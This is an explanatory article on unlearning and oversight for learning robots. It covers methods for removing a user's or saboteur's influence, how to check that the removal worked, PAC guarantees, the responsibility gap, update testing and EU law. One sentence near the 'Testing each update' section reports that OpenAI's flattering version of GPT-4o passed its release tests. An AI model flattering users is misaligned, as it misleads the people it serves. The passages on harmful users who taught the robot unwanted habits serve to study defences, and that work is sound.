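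To test whether the users' influence on one another explained the error, Pathak and Krishna ran a *frozen-robot control*, in which every user corrected the original policy instead of the current one. No user's corrections depended on another's, but one-pass retraining still ended 1.30 noise floors away. On the arm, the control reduced the error by 26 per cent, so this influence doesn't explain most of it.

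One-pass retraining loses the effect of the order in which users taught the robot, as an invented example shows. Suppose two users remain after a third is removed, and they had taken turns teaching the robot where to put a parcel on a shelf one metre wide. The first wants it at 1 and the second at 0. The robot starts at 0.5, and each session moves it halfway towards that user's preference. Over four sessions, it moves to 0.75, 0.375, 0.69 and finally 0.34. The final position is closer to the second user's preference because that user taught last. Retraining on all four sessions mixed together removes this effect and leaves the robot near 0.5 instead.

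The experiments fit this explanation. Replaying the remaining sessions in a random order moved the result 0.44 noise floors further from the goal. One-pass retraining also shifted the robot towards whichever user came first in each round, including when the researchers reversed the order. Weighting each session by how often the original training had used it did not help.

The users did influence one another, but only slightly. When the removed user was present, the others stepped in for somewhat different reasons and in somewhat different places, though no more often. A takeover limits this influence because the person taking over alone chooses the recorded action. It also lasts until the end of the run, so most of the recorded situations lie on that person's preferred route rather than the robot's.

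### Why nudges are harder to undo

Some people correct a robot by leaning on its controls while it keeps moving. Pathak and Krishna model the action that results as

a = (1 − α) a_robot + α a_person,

where a_robot is what the robot would have done, a_person is what the person wants, and α is how far the person moves the robot's action towards their own choice. When α is 0.3, the recorded correction is 70 per cent the robot's own action, and the robot's own action reflects everyone who taught it before.

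Suppose the nurse has taught the delivery robot to steer 10 degrees left at the ward door, and a porter who wants it to go straight on nudges it with α = 0.3. The log records 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 degrees left. If the hospital deletes the nurse's data and retrains the robot on the porter's, the robot learns to steer 7 degrees left, because the porter's data still contains part of what the nurse taught. If she had never taught the robot, it might have steered only 2 degrees left, and the same nudge would have been logged as 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4 degrees left.

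Replay failed in this way. It ended further from the counterfactual policy than training noise could explain when nudges moved the action between 20 and 60 per cent of the way. It also kept too much of the removed user's habits for nudges of up to 45 per cent. For any nudge up to 60 per cent, one-pass retraining was no better than leaving the robot unchanged.

An operator could try to repair the log by adding the porter's original nudge, −3 degrees, to whatever steering the replayed robot would choose. That gives 2 − 3 = −1, or 1 degree to the right, when the correct figure is 1.4 degrees to the left. The original nudge is too large because the old robot was further off course, so the porter pushed harder. In general, the rebuilt correction is wrong by α times the difference between the replayed robot's action and the old robot's. In the experiments, this repair did worse than plain replay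 at every strength of nudge.

The researchers also tried a repair that no real operator could make, because it used each user's true preferred action. For nudges of up to 30 per cent, it removed 43 to 64 per cent of the error in the robot's habits but barely changed the overall distance from the counterfactual policy. The remaining error comes from where people made their corrections. The porter corrected the robot at the ward door because that was where it went wrong. A robot without the nurse's lessons might have gone wrong by the lifts instead, and the log does not show what the porter would have done there.

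Two other methods made the robot worse at its task. *Gradient ascent* trains a policy to reproduce the removed corrections less accurately while still fitting everyone else's. It cut the success rate on the arm task from 76 to 54 per cent, because its objective does not specify how much of the user's influence to remove. The second method gave each user a small add-on network, and deleting it was meant to remove that user's influence. But the add-ons had learned to work together, and after the researchers deleted one, the arm succeeded only 2 per cent of the time.

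### Carrying on without the person

The hospital could stop listening to the nurse and let the others keep correcting the robot. Pathak and Krishna tested this with a harmful user who taught the robot to put objects down outside the goal. The habit faded quickly because the remaining users all corrected it whenever it appeared. On the arm, two more rounds of training reduced it to 7 per cent of runs, compared with 15 per cent for the robot that had never met the harmful user. Correction by the remaining users therefore reduced the behaviour more than removing the experience would have.

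A second habit was harder to remove. The harmful user also preferred one of the two gaps in the wall, and all the remaining users preferred the other. The researchers measured the share of trips through the harmful user's gap and subtracted the counterfactual robot's share. This excess fell from +0.66 to +0.18 after two rounds, but only to +0.12 after four and +0.10 after eight. The harmful user's old corrections were still in the replay buffer, and training kept reusing them. When the researchers deleted those corrections and changed nothing else, the excess was +0.02 after two rounds and +0.01 after eight.

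The buffer did not always have this effect. When the remaining users disagreed about which gap was better, the habit faded completely whether or not the old corrections stayed. With nudges of 30 per cent, the habit started at only +0.17 and was gone within two rounds. But deleting old data takes little effort, and if a robot's present teachers all oppose a habit, it may remove what further teaching leaves behind.

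Deleting the right data requires knowing which users taught the robot the habit. The researchers tried to identify them from the log, in a test with six users whose preferences were chosen at random. They removed each user in turn by replay, ranked the users by how much the robot's behaviour changed, and compared this ranking with the one from full reruns. With takeovers, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Counting how many of each user's corrections pushed in the relevant direction did about as well, at 0.24, and needed no training. Noise in the reruns may explain part of the weak agreement.

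Replay was more useful for finding a single culprit. It identified the most influential of the six users in 45 to 50 per cent of cases, while counting did so in 17 per cent, which is no better than chance. When one of three users was clearly harmful, replay identified that user in 85 to 95 per cent of the repeated experiments. A hospital could therefore probably use replay to identify a saboteur, but should be wary of using it to blame one of six well-meaning nurses.

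These experiments used small networks and simulated users with fixed preferences. Real people are inconsistent, and they mix takeovers with nudges. The effects were also small. Before any removal, the distance between the robot's policy and the counterfactual policy was only 1.0 to 1.75 times the noise floor, so in some conditions the user to be removed had changed the robot's actions hardly more than chance did. The conclusions depend on comparisons over 10 or 20 repeats, and nobody has checked whether they hold for a large vision-language-action model or with human teachers.

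### Exact removal and its price

Replay resembles an older method, SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. SISA saves checkpoints during training and retrains only from the last one before the unwanted data arrived. If the nurse first appears in the ninth of twelve sessions, the hospital keeps the first eight and repeats the last four without her data. If she appears in the first session, it has to repeat almost everything. The log and every checkpoint saved after she arrived also contain her influence, so to honour her request the hospital has to delete them once the replay is finished.

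A learner designed for removal from the start can avoid much of this repetition. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) requires the result of unlearning to have exactly the same probability distribution as if a fixed dummy user had taken part instead of the removed user. The dummy keeps the learner's running totals in order.

Their method depends on *stability*. A learner is ρ-stable if changing one user's data shifts the probability of any outcome by at most ρ. The method achieves this by adding random noise to the learner's counts of what it has experienced. A single user then makes so little difference that the existing result can usually serve as the result without that user, and the system only occasionally has to recompute anything.

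A removal is expected to take a fraction ρ√(ln T) of the computation needed for retraining, where T is the number of trips. For 10,000 trips, √(ln T) is about 3, so a removal takes roughly 30 per cent of that computation if ρ is 0.1 and 3 per cent if ρ is 0.01. But a smaller ρ requires more noise, which makes the robot learn more slowly. One part of the guaranteed limit on the reward it loses while learning is proportional to 1/ρ, so cutting ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 makes that part ten times larger. Nguyen-Tang and Arora also prove that every stable learner must lose some extra reward because of its stability.

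Like the convergence theorem for Q-learning, the guarantee requires a finite table and an unchanging environment, so it does not cover the delivery robot. Each trip counts as one user, so a nurse who corrected 100 trips would count as 100 users. The mathematics also defines a user as a complete list of responses to everything the robot might have done, but a hospital records only what happened on each actual trip. A hospital that had to retrain the robot from scratch would face the same gap in its records that makes nudges so hard to undo.

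### A repaired robot that still carries traces

Removal is simpler to define when people record all the demonstrations before training begins. None of them depends on the robot, so the counterfactual policy is the one that results from retraining without the unwanted demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, used this as the standard for judging cheaper edits. (They are not the team that ran the bee experiments.)

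Researchers trained a robot arm to place a cup using 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong place and knock things over. They then tried to remove the influence of those 30 from the trained policy. They asked whether the edited policy acted like one retrained without them, and whether someone could still detect that it had been trained on them.

They tested for this with a *membership attack*, which checks whether the policy reproduces the removed demonstrations more accurately than similar ones it never saw. The score is the chance that the policy reproduces a randomly chosen removed demonstration more accurately than a randomly chosen unseen one. A score of 1 means the attack separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. Policies retrained without the 30 demonstrations scored 0.639 on average, and the researchers attribute the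 excess over 0.5 to the small number of demonstrations in the test.

One edit, called *redirect*, trained the policy towards correct actions at the point where the bad demonstrations depart from the good ones. On the physical arm, the policy succeeded in 5 of 20 trials before the edit and 18 after it, compared with 20 for the retrained policy. But the membership attack scored 1.000 both before and after the edit, and the policy's actions at that point moved only about a quarter of the way towards those of a retrained policy.

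Li and colleagues traced this mismatch to where the edit acts. The moments when the robot commits to the wrong release point make up 8.6 per cent of the bad demonstrations. The redirect edit changed the policy at those moments but left it almost as accurate as before on the final part of each demonstration. The attack averages over the whole recording, so it still succeeded.

By contrast, one series of gradient ascent edits lowered the attack's score to 0.650, close to the retrained policies' average, but moved the robot's actions further from theirs. With more training, the policy's error on the bad demonstrations rose to 1.83 times that of a policy that had never seen them. An error that high is itself a sign that somebody has edited the policy. The final version succeeded in 7 of 20 trials. When the researchers repeated the edits on two other trained policies, the attack still detected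 the data.

The team also tested a vision-language-action model with about three billion weights. Continuing to train it on the good demonstrations raised its success from 2 to 18 trials out of 20, compared with 19 for retraining. However, its actions in the recorded situations moved only 4.6 per cent of the way towards the retrained policy's, and the membership attack again scored 1.000. An engineer who checked only the success rate would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the 30 demonstrations had been removed.

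The evidence is limited because every physical trial used the same cup task and the researchers tested one policy after another instead of alternating between them, so changes in the equipment could have affected the comparison. For the smaller policy, they also trained 19 separate versions without the bad demonstrations and compared the edited policies with these on both measures together. Every edited policy was more unusual than all 19, which gives a p-value of 0.05, the lowest possible with that many versions.

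### Why poor performance is a poor target

A hospital that cares only about the ward habit does not need the counterfactual policy, but it still has to say what the robot should do instead. One early definition of unlearning gets this wrong. *Reinforcement Unlearning*, which Ye and colleagues released in 2023, defines success for an agent trained in several environments as performing poorly in the chosen environment while still doing well in the others. As Nguyen-Tang and Arora explain, this method removes a whole environment, not one user's trips.

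Poor performance is easy to measure, but an agent that had never seen the environment might still do fairly well there. A delivery robot trained in three hospitals might manage 70 per cent of its deliveries in a fourth, because corridors and lifts are much alike. If a robot trained in all four fails on 95 per cent of deliveries in the fourth after that hospital asks the fleet operator to remove its data, the operator has overshot, as gradient ascent did with the cup. Anyone who saw the failures could also tell which hospital had made the request.

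The definition works no better for removing a behaviour. A robot that performs poorly in the ward may stop between the beds or run into one. The hospital wants a robot that avoids the ward but can still leave it competently if it ends up inside.

### Three ways to edit a large policy

More recent methods try to remove a specific behaviour while preserving the others. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) starts from the fact that a vision-language-action model can store a bad habit in several places. The part that processes images might react too strongly to the ward door. The *projector*, which passes visual information to the language part, might link the door to the wrong instruction. The layers that choose actions might be biased towards turning left, whatever the camera shows.

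VLA-Forget edits these parts in that order. It chooses the layers that matter most to the unwanted behaviour, with least conflict with the rest, and trains small add-on weights there to minimise

L_retain + λ₁L_features − λ₂L_forget − λ₃L_mismatch.

L_retain is the error on behaviour the robot should keep, and L_features is the change in how the network represents ordinary scenes. Both should be small. L_forget is the error on the unwanted behaviour, and L_mismatch is the distance from the original policy's response to the same situations. Both should be large, so they have minus signs. Each λ sets the weight of its term.

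On recorded data from real robots, the edited model's accuracy at reproducing the unwanted actions fell by 88 percentage points, and its accuracy on actions it was supposed to keep fell by 21 points. The edited model succeeded at 78 per cent of benchmark tasks and did something unsafe or forbidden in 5 per cent of the safety tests. A model edited with gradient ascent had the same violation rate but succeeded at only 40 per cent of the tasks. Ranjan and Polyzou give no success rate for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much the edit reduced task success. They ran no trials on a physical robot.

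Ranjan and Polyzou checked whether the edit survived *quantisation*, in which engineers round a network's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Rounding can undo a small edit and bring the old behaviour back. After rounding to 4 bits, safety violations rose from 5 to 8 per cent for VLA-Forget and from 5 to 16 per cent for gradient ascent. The researchers leave open whether their method removes what the model learned or mainly suppresses it.

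In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) look for the internal signals that accompany a fault they call *state hallucination*. A robot with this fault closes its gripper on empty air, then moves to the destination and opens the gripper there, as if it were holding the object.

The method first trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that describes the policy's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a list of 4,096. It then gives each feature a score for how strongly it goes with the fault:

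score = m_H − ½(m_S + m_F).

Here m_H is the feature's average peak activity in failures with hallucination, m_S is its average peak in clean successes, and m_F is its average peak in other failures. A feature with averages of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 in these three groups scores 0.5. The method combines this score with others that favour features specific to hallucination, then selects five features to suppress and five to strengthen, each tied to one region of the image, such as the gripper. It then adjusts the policy so that the first five become less active during hallucinations and the other five become more active during successes.

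Across two simulated benchmarks with different models, the share of runs with a hallucination fell from 55.0 to 33.5 per cent, and clean successes rose from 27.5 to 52.2 per cent. On average, the edited policies preserved 89 per cent of what had gone right before, counting both successful runs and steps without hallucination. In 50 trials on a Franka arm, clean successes rose by 20 percentage points. Gradient ascent increased hallucinations on both simulated benchmarks and cut overall success to zero on one and to 4.8 per cent on the other.

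This is a considerable improvement, but a third of the simulated runs still contained the fault. The features were chosen because they accompany hallucinations, and the policy may still make the same mistake without them. A delivery robot that sometimes sets off without its linen would probably do so less often after such an edit, but hospital staff would still have to check its basket.

The third method changes which of several learned strategies the robot uses. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has learned from varied demonstrations to hand over a knife either handle first or blade first. Both count as completing the task, so the success rate alone would not reveal the problem.

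Their method, called MoRE, trains a small classifier to recognise from the policy's internal activity or planned movement which strategy it is following. It then adjusts the policy to reduce

−log(p₁ + p₂ + …),

where the terms in the sum are the classifier's probabilities for the acceptable strategies. If these add up to 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and it falls to zero as they approach 1. A second loss keeps the policy good at the strategies it should use. The developers discard the classifier afterwards, so the robot runs as fast as before.

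MoRE edits an example only while the classifier gives the unwanted strategy a probability below a half. In the hospital, it would train the robot's approach to the ward door but not the drive between the beds, when it is too late to choose the corridor. On one simulated task, removing this restriction lowered the success rate from 80.7 to 72.7 per cent.

Across four simulated tasks, the edit raised the share of runs that completed the task in an acceptable way by an average of 44 percentage points. It took fewer than 500 training steps per target. The edit can also work without the original demonstrations. On one task, using labelled recordings of the robot's own runs raised the share of acceptable runs from 48 to 88 per cent. Editing caused some loss of ability. A simulated four-legged robot that had always completed its route did so in 84.7 per cent of runs after editing, while one retrained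 on suitable demonstrations always completed it.

Wang and colleagues also used a Franka arm for four physical tasks. After they edited the knife policy to offer the handle, the robot completed the handover in 15 of 20 trials, offering the handle in 12 and the blade in three. They describe the method as a way to control strategies and not as a certified safety measure, which seems right.

### How to tell whether unlearning worked

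The papers that tested trained policies used different evidence of success:

| Work | Where the researchers tested behaviour | Comparison with a policy that never had the data | Search for traces of the data | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and Krishna | New runs of the same two tasks | Yes, by rerunning the whole history | Yes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Recorded situations and 20 fixed cup positions | Yes, by retraining | Yes | Yes |
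| Ranjan and Polyzou | Normal and contradictory instructions, and rounded weights | No | No | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Varied lighting, backgrounds and kitchens | No | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | New starting positions | Success rates only | No | Yes |

The most direct way for a hospital to check that the ward habit is gone is to watch the robot in new situations, but a short test can miss a great deal. The unedited vision-language-action model in the cup experiments knocked things over from most starting positions but behaved perfectly from two. Anyone who tested only those two would have thought there was nothing to remove. Li and colleagues also warn that their repairs held only in situations like those in the training data. The hospital's robot might likewise pass the ward door correctly when it comes from the usual direction but turn in when it comes from the lifts.

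Looking for traces of the data is a better test of the nurse's request than of the hospital's, but even for the nurse, finding no trace can mislead. On the simulated delivery task, Pathak and Krishna's membership attack found no trace of any user in any policy, even the one trained on all of them, although those users had changed what the robot did. The attack detected a user only on the arm, and only after nudges, with a score of 0.59 that replay and retraining brought back to about 0.5. The cup experiments showed the opposite, a perfect score for a robot that had nearly stopped making the mistake. A hospital that has promised to remove someone's influence therefore needs to check both the robot's actions and the traces of the data.

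None of the five papers seems to have used the savings test, which distinguishes suppression from erasure by measuring how quickly the removed behaviour returns with further training. This may be the most important omission for a robot that keeps learning at work. The redirect edit, which belongs to the same family as MoRE, left the later part of the bad demonstrations almost untouched. If MoRE does the same to a delivery robot, the robot will still be able to navigate between the beds, and a few rewarded turns at the ward door could restore the whole shortcut.

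Wang and colleagues could run the savings test with little extra work, because they have already trained comparison policies only on demonstrations of the acceptable strategies.

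## What a maker can promise about a robot that keeps learning

A hospital that buys a delivery robot would like the manual to guarantee how the robot will behave in normal use. In *Learning robots and human responsibility*, Marino and Tamburrini (2006) concluded that the maker of a learning robot might not be able to give such a guarantee. Convergence theorems are little help, since robots in actual use don't meet their conditions. They therefore looked at a theory that deals with a limited number of examples, which is all any robot gets.

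### PAC learning

Leslie Valiant introduced the theory of *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning in 1984. In this theory, a learner receives random examples with the right answers and has to find a rule that also works on new examples. A class of rules is *PAC-learnable* if, for any error rate ε and any risk of failure δ, the learner can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. The learner must also do this with a reasonable number of examples and a reasonable amount of computation.

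In the simplest case, the learner has a list of |H| rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits all m examples. A rule that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time has less than a (1 − ε)^m chance of fitting them all. The chance that any such rule on the list does so is therefore less than |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is below δ once

m ≥ [ln|H| + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

With 1,000 possible rules for when the robot may enter a ward, about 990 examples are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the chosen rule is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time.

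Such a promise would be useful to a hospital. But the part of Physical Intelligence's model that handles movement has 860 million adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, the formula requires about 950 billion examples, or some 600 years of observations at fifty a second. Networks learn from far fewer in practice, so the formula greatly overestimates how many they need. Even so, a manufacturer can't use it to certify a robot that has seen only a tiny fraction of the required examples.

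Marino and Tamburrini also point out that some simple classes of rules are not PAC-learnable. Their example is rules of the form "A and B, or C and D", such as "enter if the door is open and a nurse is present, or if the alarm is on and the lift is broken". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the proof applies only to learners that must give their answer in that form, and it relies on a widely believed conjecture about computation. The same rule can be written as "A or C, and A or D, and B or C, and B or D", and an efficient learner can find it in that form. But if standard assumptions in cryptography are correct, some richer classes, including certain neural networks, can't be learned efficiently in any form, so their general point still holds.

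The theory's assumptions are a bigger problem, because the manufacturer can't check them. The theory assumes that the learner's list contains a rule close to the right one. Marino and Tamburrini ask what the right rule is when the task is to recognise tigers in pictures, and "don't disturb the patients" is no easier to define. The theory also assumes that every label is correct and that the examples come from a fixed source, but a robot that changes its policy changes what it sees.

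Engineers more often test a trained system on examples they kept out of its training. Marino and Tamburrini reply that this test works only if the examples are representative, which is as hard to prove as any other prediction from past experience. *Learning robots interacting with humans* (Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini, 2008) traces the limits on predicting and controlling these robots to such unproven assumptions.

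Even a valid PAC guarantee limits only how often the robot is wrong. An error on 1 per cent of trips might mean that it waits at the wrong lift, or that it pulls out a patient's drip, so a hospital would also want to know how serious the errors could be.

### The responsibility gap

If nobody can predict what a robot will do, it is unclear who should answer for the harm it causes. In 2004 Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can. Marino and Tamburrini set out his argument in four steps:

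1. Programmers, manufacturers and users may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do in normal use, and so can't choose their own actions accordingly.
2. None of them therefore has full control over the chain of events that leads from building and using the robot to the damage.
3. A person is responsible for something only if that person has control over it.
4. So none of them is responsible. As there is nobody else to hold responsible, traditional ideas of responsibility leave a gap.

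Matthias argues that a manual normally passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying how a machine behaves. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A robot that keeps learning fits neither case. Matthias imagines an advanced version of Aibo, Sony's robot pet, that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and injures a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents had no reason to expect it.

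Marino and Tamburrini think that only moral responsibility, if any, requires control. The law has long made parents, pet owners and factory owners pay for harm they did not directly cause, and it makes producers pay on the principle that whoever profits from an activity should bear its costs. Society has to decide which kinds of damage it will tolerate and how to share out the compensation.

This settles who might pay for the child's injury, but philosophers still disagree about whether anyone deserves blame for it. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that people hold one another responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or imposing a sanction, and that these practices are flexible enough to cover harm done by machines. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher accepted that there are gaps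 in responsibility and argued that some are welcome, because handing a machine a choice with no good option can spare people the burden of making it. Danaher's argument is hard to apply to the gallop, because nobody faced a choice of that kind in deciding how the toy should walk.

The inference from being unable to predict a robot's behaviour to being unable to control it is also doubtful. Even without choosing the gallop, Sony would still have chosen to sell a robot that could change its gait with nobody checking. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, allowing that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He answers that society can't do without machines that learn as they operate. But with batch retraining, a robot can collect experience at work while its manufacturer decides when the policy changes. The manufacturer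 can then promise that the policy won't change without its approval.

### Testing each update

The manufacturer can promise to test every new version before release, and to return to the last approved version if a released one turns out badly. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, made the first half of this promise precise. The user chooses a minimum performance, typically that of the current policy, and an acceptable risk δ, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm either returns a new policy or reports "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. It has four steps:

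1. Put a fifth of the recorded runs into a training set and the rest into a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Use the test set to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance, by a method that overestimates the true value with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise keep the current policy.

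The test set has to stay separate because a bad policy can pass by luck. If engineers tried 20 bad candidates, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one passing would be 64 per cent.

For the delivery robot, suppose that a candidate makes 200 independent test trips and 180 of them succeed. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a standard result about averages of scores between 0 and 1, gives a lower bound on its true success rate of

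0.90 − √[ln(1/δ) / (2 × 200)] = 0.90 − √(3.00/400) ≈ 0.81.

The hospital can therefore claim a success rate of at least 81 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The candidate passes if the current policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but fails if the current policy succeeds 85 per cent of the time, even though the candidate is probably better. Reducing the margin from nearly nine points to five would take about 600 trips, and to one point about 15,000. An exact calculation for plain successes and failures gives a less cautious bound of about 86 per cent, but Hoeffding's inequality also covers partial scores.

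The hospital learns much less about rare behaviour from the same 200 trips. A robot that did something unwanted on 1.5 per cent of its trips would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing all 200 without doing it. If the hospital never sees the behaviour, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is no higher than about 1.5 per cent. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 trips without an incident, or 5,000 hours of driving at ten minutes a trip.

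Testers also have to look for the behaviour. If they record only deliveries, the shortcut through the ward may help the candidate pass. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o similarly did well in its release tests.

### Testing on old data

Thomas and colleagues avoid running an untested candidate by estimating its performance from runs of earlier policies. Each old run counts for more or less according to how likely the candidate would have been to act in the same way. For example, suppose the current policy takes the corridor on 20 per cent of trips and the candidate would take it on 80 per cent. Each recorded corridor trip then counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, and each ward trip counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times. If 90 per cent of corridor trips and 60 per cent of ward trips succeed, the weighted average is

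0.2 × 4 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.84,

which is what the candidate would achieve.

This works well for one decision, but evaluating a whole trip means multiplying the ratios for all its actions. If the candidate were 5 per cent more likely than the current policy to take each of the 240 actions in a recorded trip, that trip would get a weight of about 120,000. A few such trips would dominate the estimate, and the lower bound would be too low to be useful. The method also requires a record of how likely the current policy was to take each action. For a robot that issues dozens of commands a second, supervised trials are probably the more realistic test.

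The researchers tested the algorithm on three problems, none involving a robot: a small grid maze, a standard simulation in which a weak car has to get up a hill, and the choice of advertisements for visitors to a website. With the strictest bound, the algorithm needed 900 runs of the car problem before it approved an improvement, or 400 with a better way of choosing the candidate. A looser bound, based on assumptions that are usually not quite true, allowed it to approve one after as few as 50. Across repeated experiments, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6 per cent of the time on the car problem and never on the other two, well within the 5 per cent allowed.

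Each time a learning robot is updated, there is another chance of approving a bad policy. The 2015 paper gave the risk over k updates as at most 2δ, where δ is the risk allowed for each update. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With weekly updates and a risk of 5 per cent each, the limit reaches 100 per cent after 20 weeks and no longer guarantees anything about the whole series. To keep the total risk for a year at 5 per cent, the hospital would have to allow each update a risk of only about 0.1 per cent. The same 180 successes in 200 trips would then support a claim of at least 77 per cent success, instead of 81.

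### What going back loses

Suppose the hospital approved one version in March and another in June, and in September discovers that the June version cuts through the ward. Returning to the March version removes the shortcut if that version never had it, but it also removes everything useful the robot has learned since, such as how to use a new lift. The engineers could instead replay the logged updates without the ones that taught the shortcut, but people made the logged corrections to a robot that had already changed, so those corrections may not suit the replayed version.

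The engineers also have to delete the recorded ward trips from the replay buffer, or the next candidate may relearn the shortcut. The March version may already have had the habit, but too rarely for it to show up in 200 trips.

Testing also slows the robot's learning, which may make the learning useless for tasks that change quickly. Matthias describes a 90-floor office building with 16 learning lifts and a week-long conference on the 34th floor. The lifts should learn to wait on that floor when idle, then stop when the conference ends. If each update takes a fortnight to test, the lifts will not start waiting there until after the conference has ended.

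### When conditions change

The calculated bound applies only while the robot works in the same conditions as the test. Thomas and colleagues assume that the starting situations, the rewards and the way the world responds to each action stay the same, and they say their guarantees are only approximate otherwise.

Suppose the delivery robot succeeds on 95 per cent of trips when the corridor is clear and on 50 per cent when it is partly blocked. If the corridor is partly blocked on one test trip in nine, the robot succeeds on 90 per cent of test trips, and the hospital can claim a success rate of at least 81 per cent. If building work then partly blocks the corridor on 40 per cent of trips, the success rate drops to 77 per cent. The claim is now false, although the test was sound and the policy has not changed. The March version's approval can lapse in the same way, so the hospital may need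 to retest that version before relying on it.

A manual could therefore honestly state that this version completed 180 of 200 trips in a particular hospital in March, list the behaviours the testers looked for, and promise that no update will reach the robot without passing the same test. Matthias would not accept this as an answer to his question. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors and does not settle who is responsible for them. But the hospital would know what risk it is taking, and the manufacturer would be answerable for having run the test honestly.

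### What EU law requires

In the European Union, a manufacturer's liability does not depend only on what it promises. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability rules. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024). An injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

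Under Article 7(2)(c), courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. This is much closer to Marino and Tamburrini's view than to Matthias's. The manufacturer can't avoid this liability with a warning in the manual, because a contract cannot exclude or limit liability to injured people, as the legal guide Product Law Perspective (2026) notes.

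The directive leaves some gaps. A manufacturer can generally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. It is not yet clear how courts will apply this defence to a habit a robot learned after sale. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, including injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property. A patient who merely sleeps badly because a robot keeps driving past would probably have no claim.

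The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, deals with design and applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. For the hospital, the effect of the first requirement depends largely on how the manufacturer defines the movement space. A robot that delivers linen to the wards has to be allowed into them, so a shortcut past the beds might not breach the rule. The correction requirement concerns safety and does not obviously oblige anyone to erase what the robot has learned.

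The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has two provisions on *high-risk* systems that continue to learn after sale. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. A fleet of robots that copies its own successful runs could easily create such a feedback loop. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the official check that a system meets the rules, after any substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A provider could presumably document limits on what may change and the tests each update must pass, but it can't list every habit the system might learn. It is unclear how much detail would be enough.

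Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) leaves Articles 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged, but neither now applies directly to robots that count as machinery. EUROGIP's analysis of the change, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, says that machinery manufacturers will in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The two articles remain relevant to other learning products, such as medical devices. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15(4), take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as certain biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

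For machinery, the European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. They will cover AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product. Under the amended Act, software used only to make a service more efficient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer might argue that choosing a delivery route only affects efficiency, while a hospital whose robot drives past patients' beds might argue that a failure would endanger patients.

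The Commission's new rules must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and four other named articles. They don't have to reflect Article 43, so a robot manufacturer can't yet assume that it will be able to have a range of future learning approved in advance, as the maker of a learning medical device could under Article 43(4).
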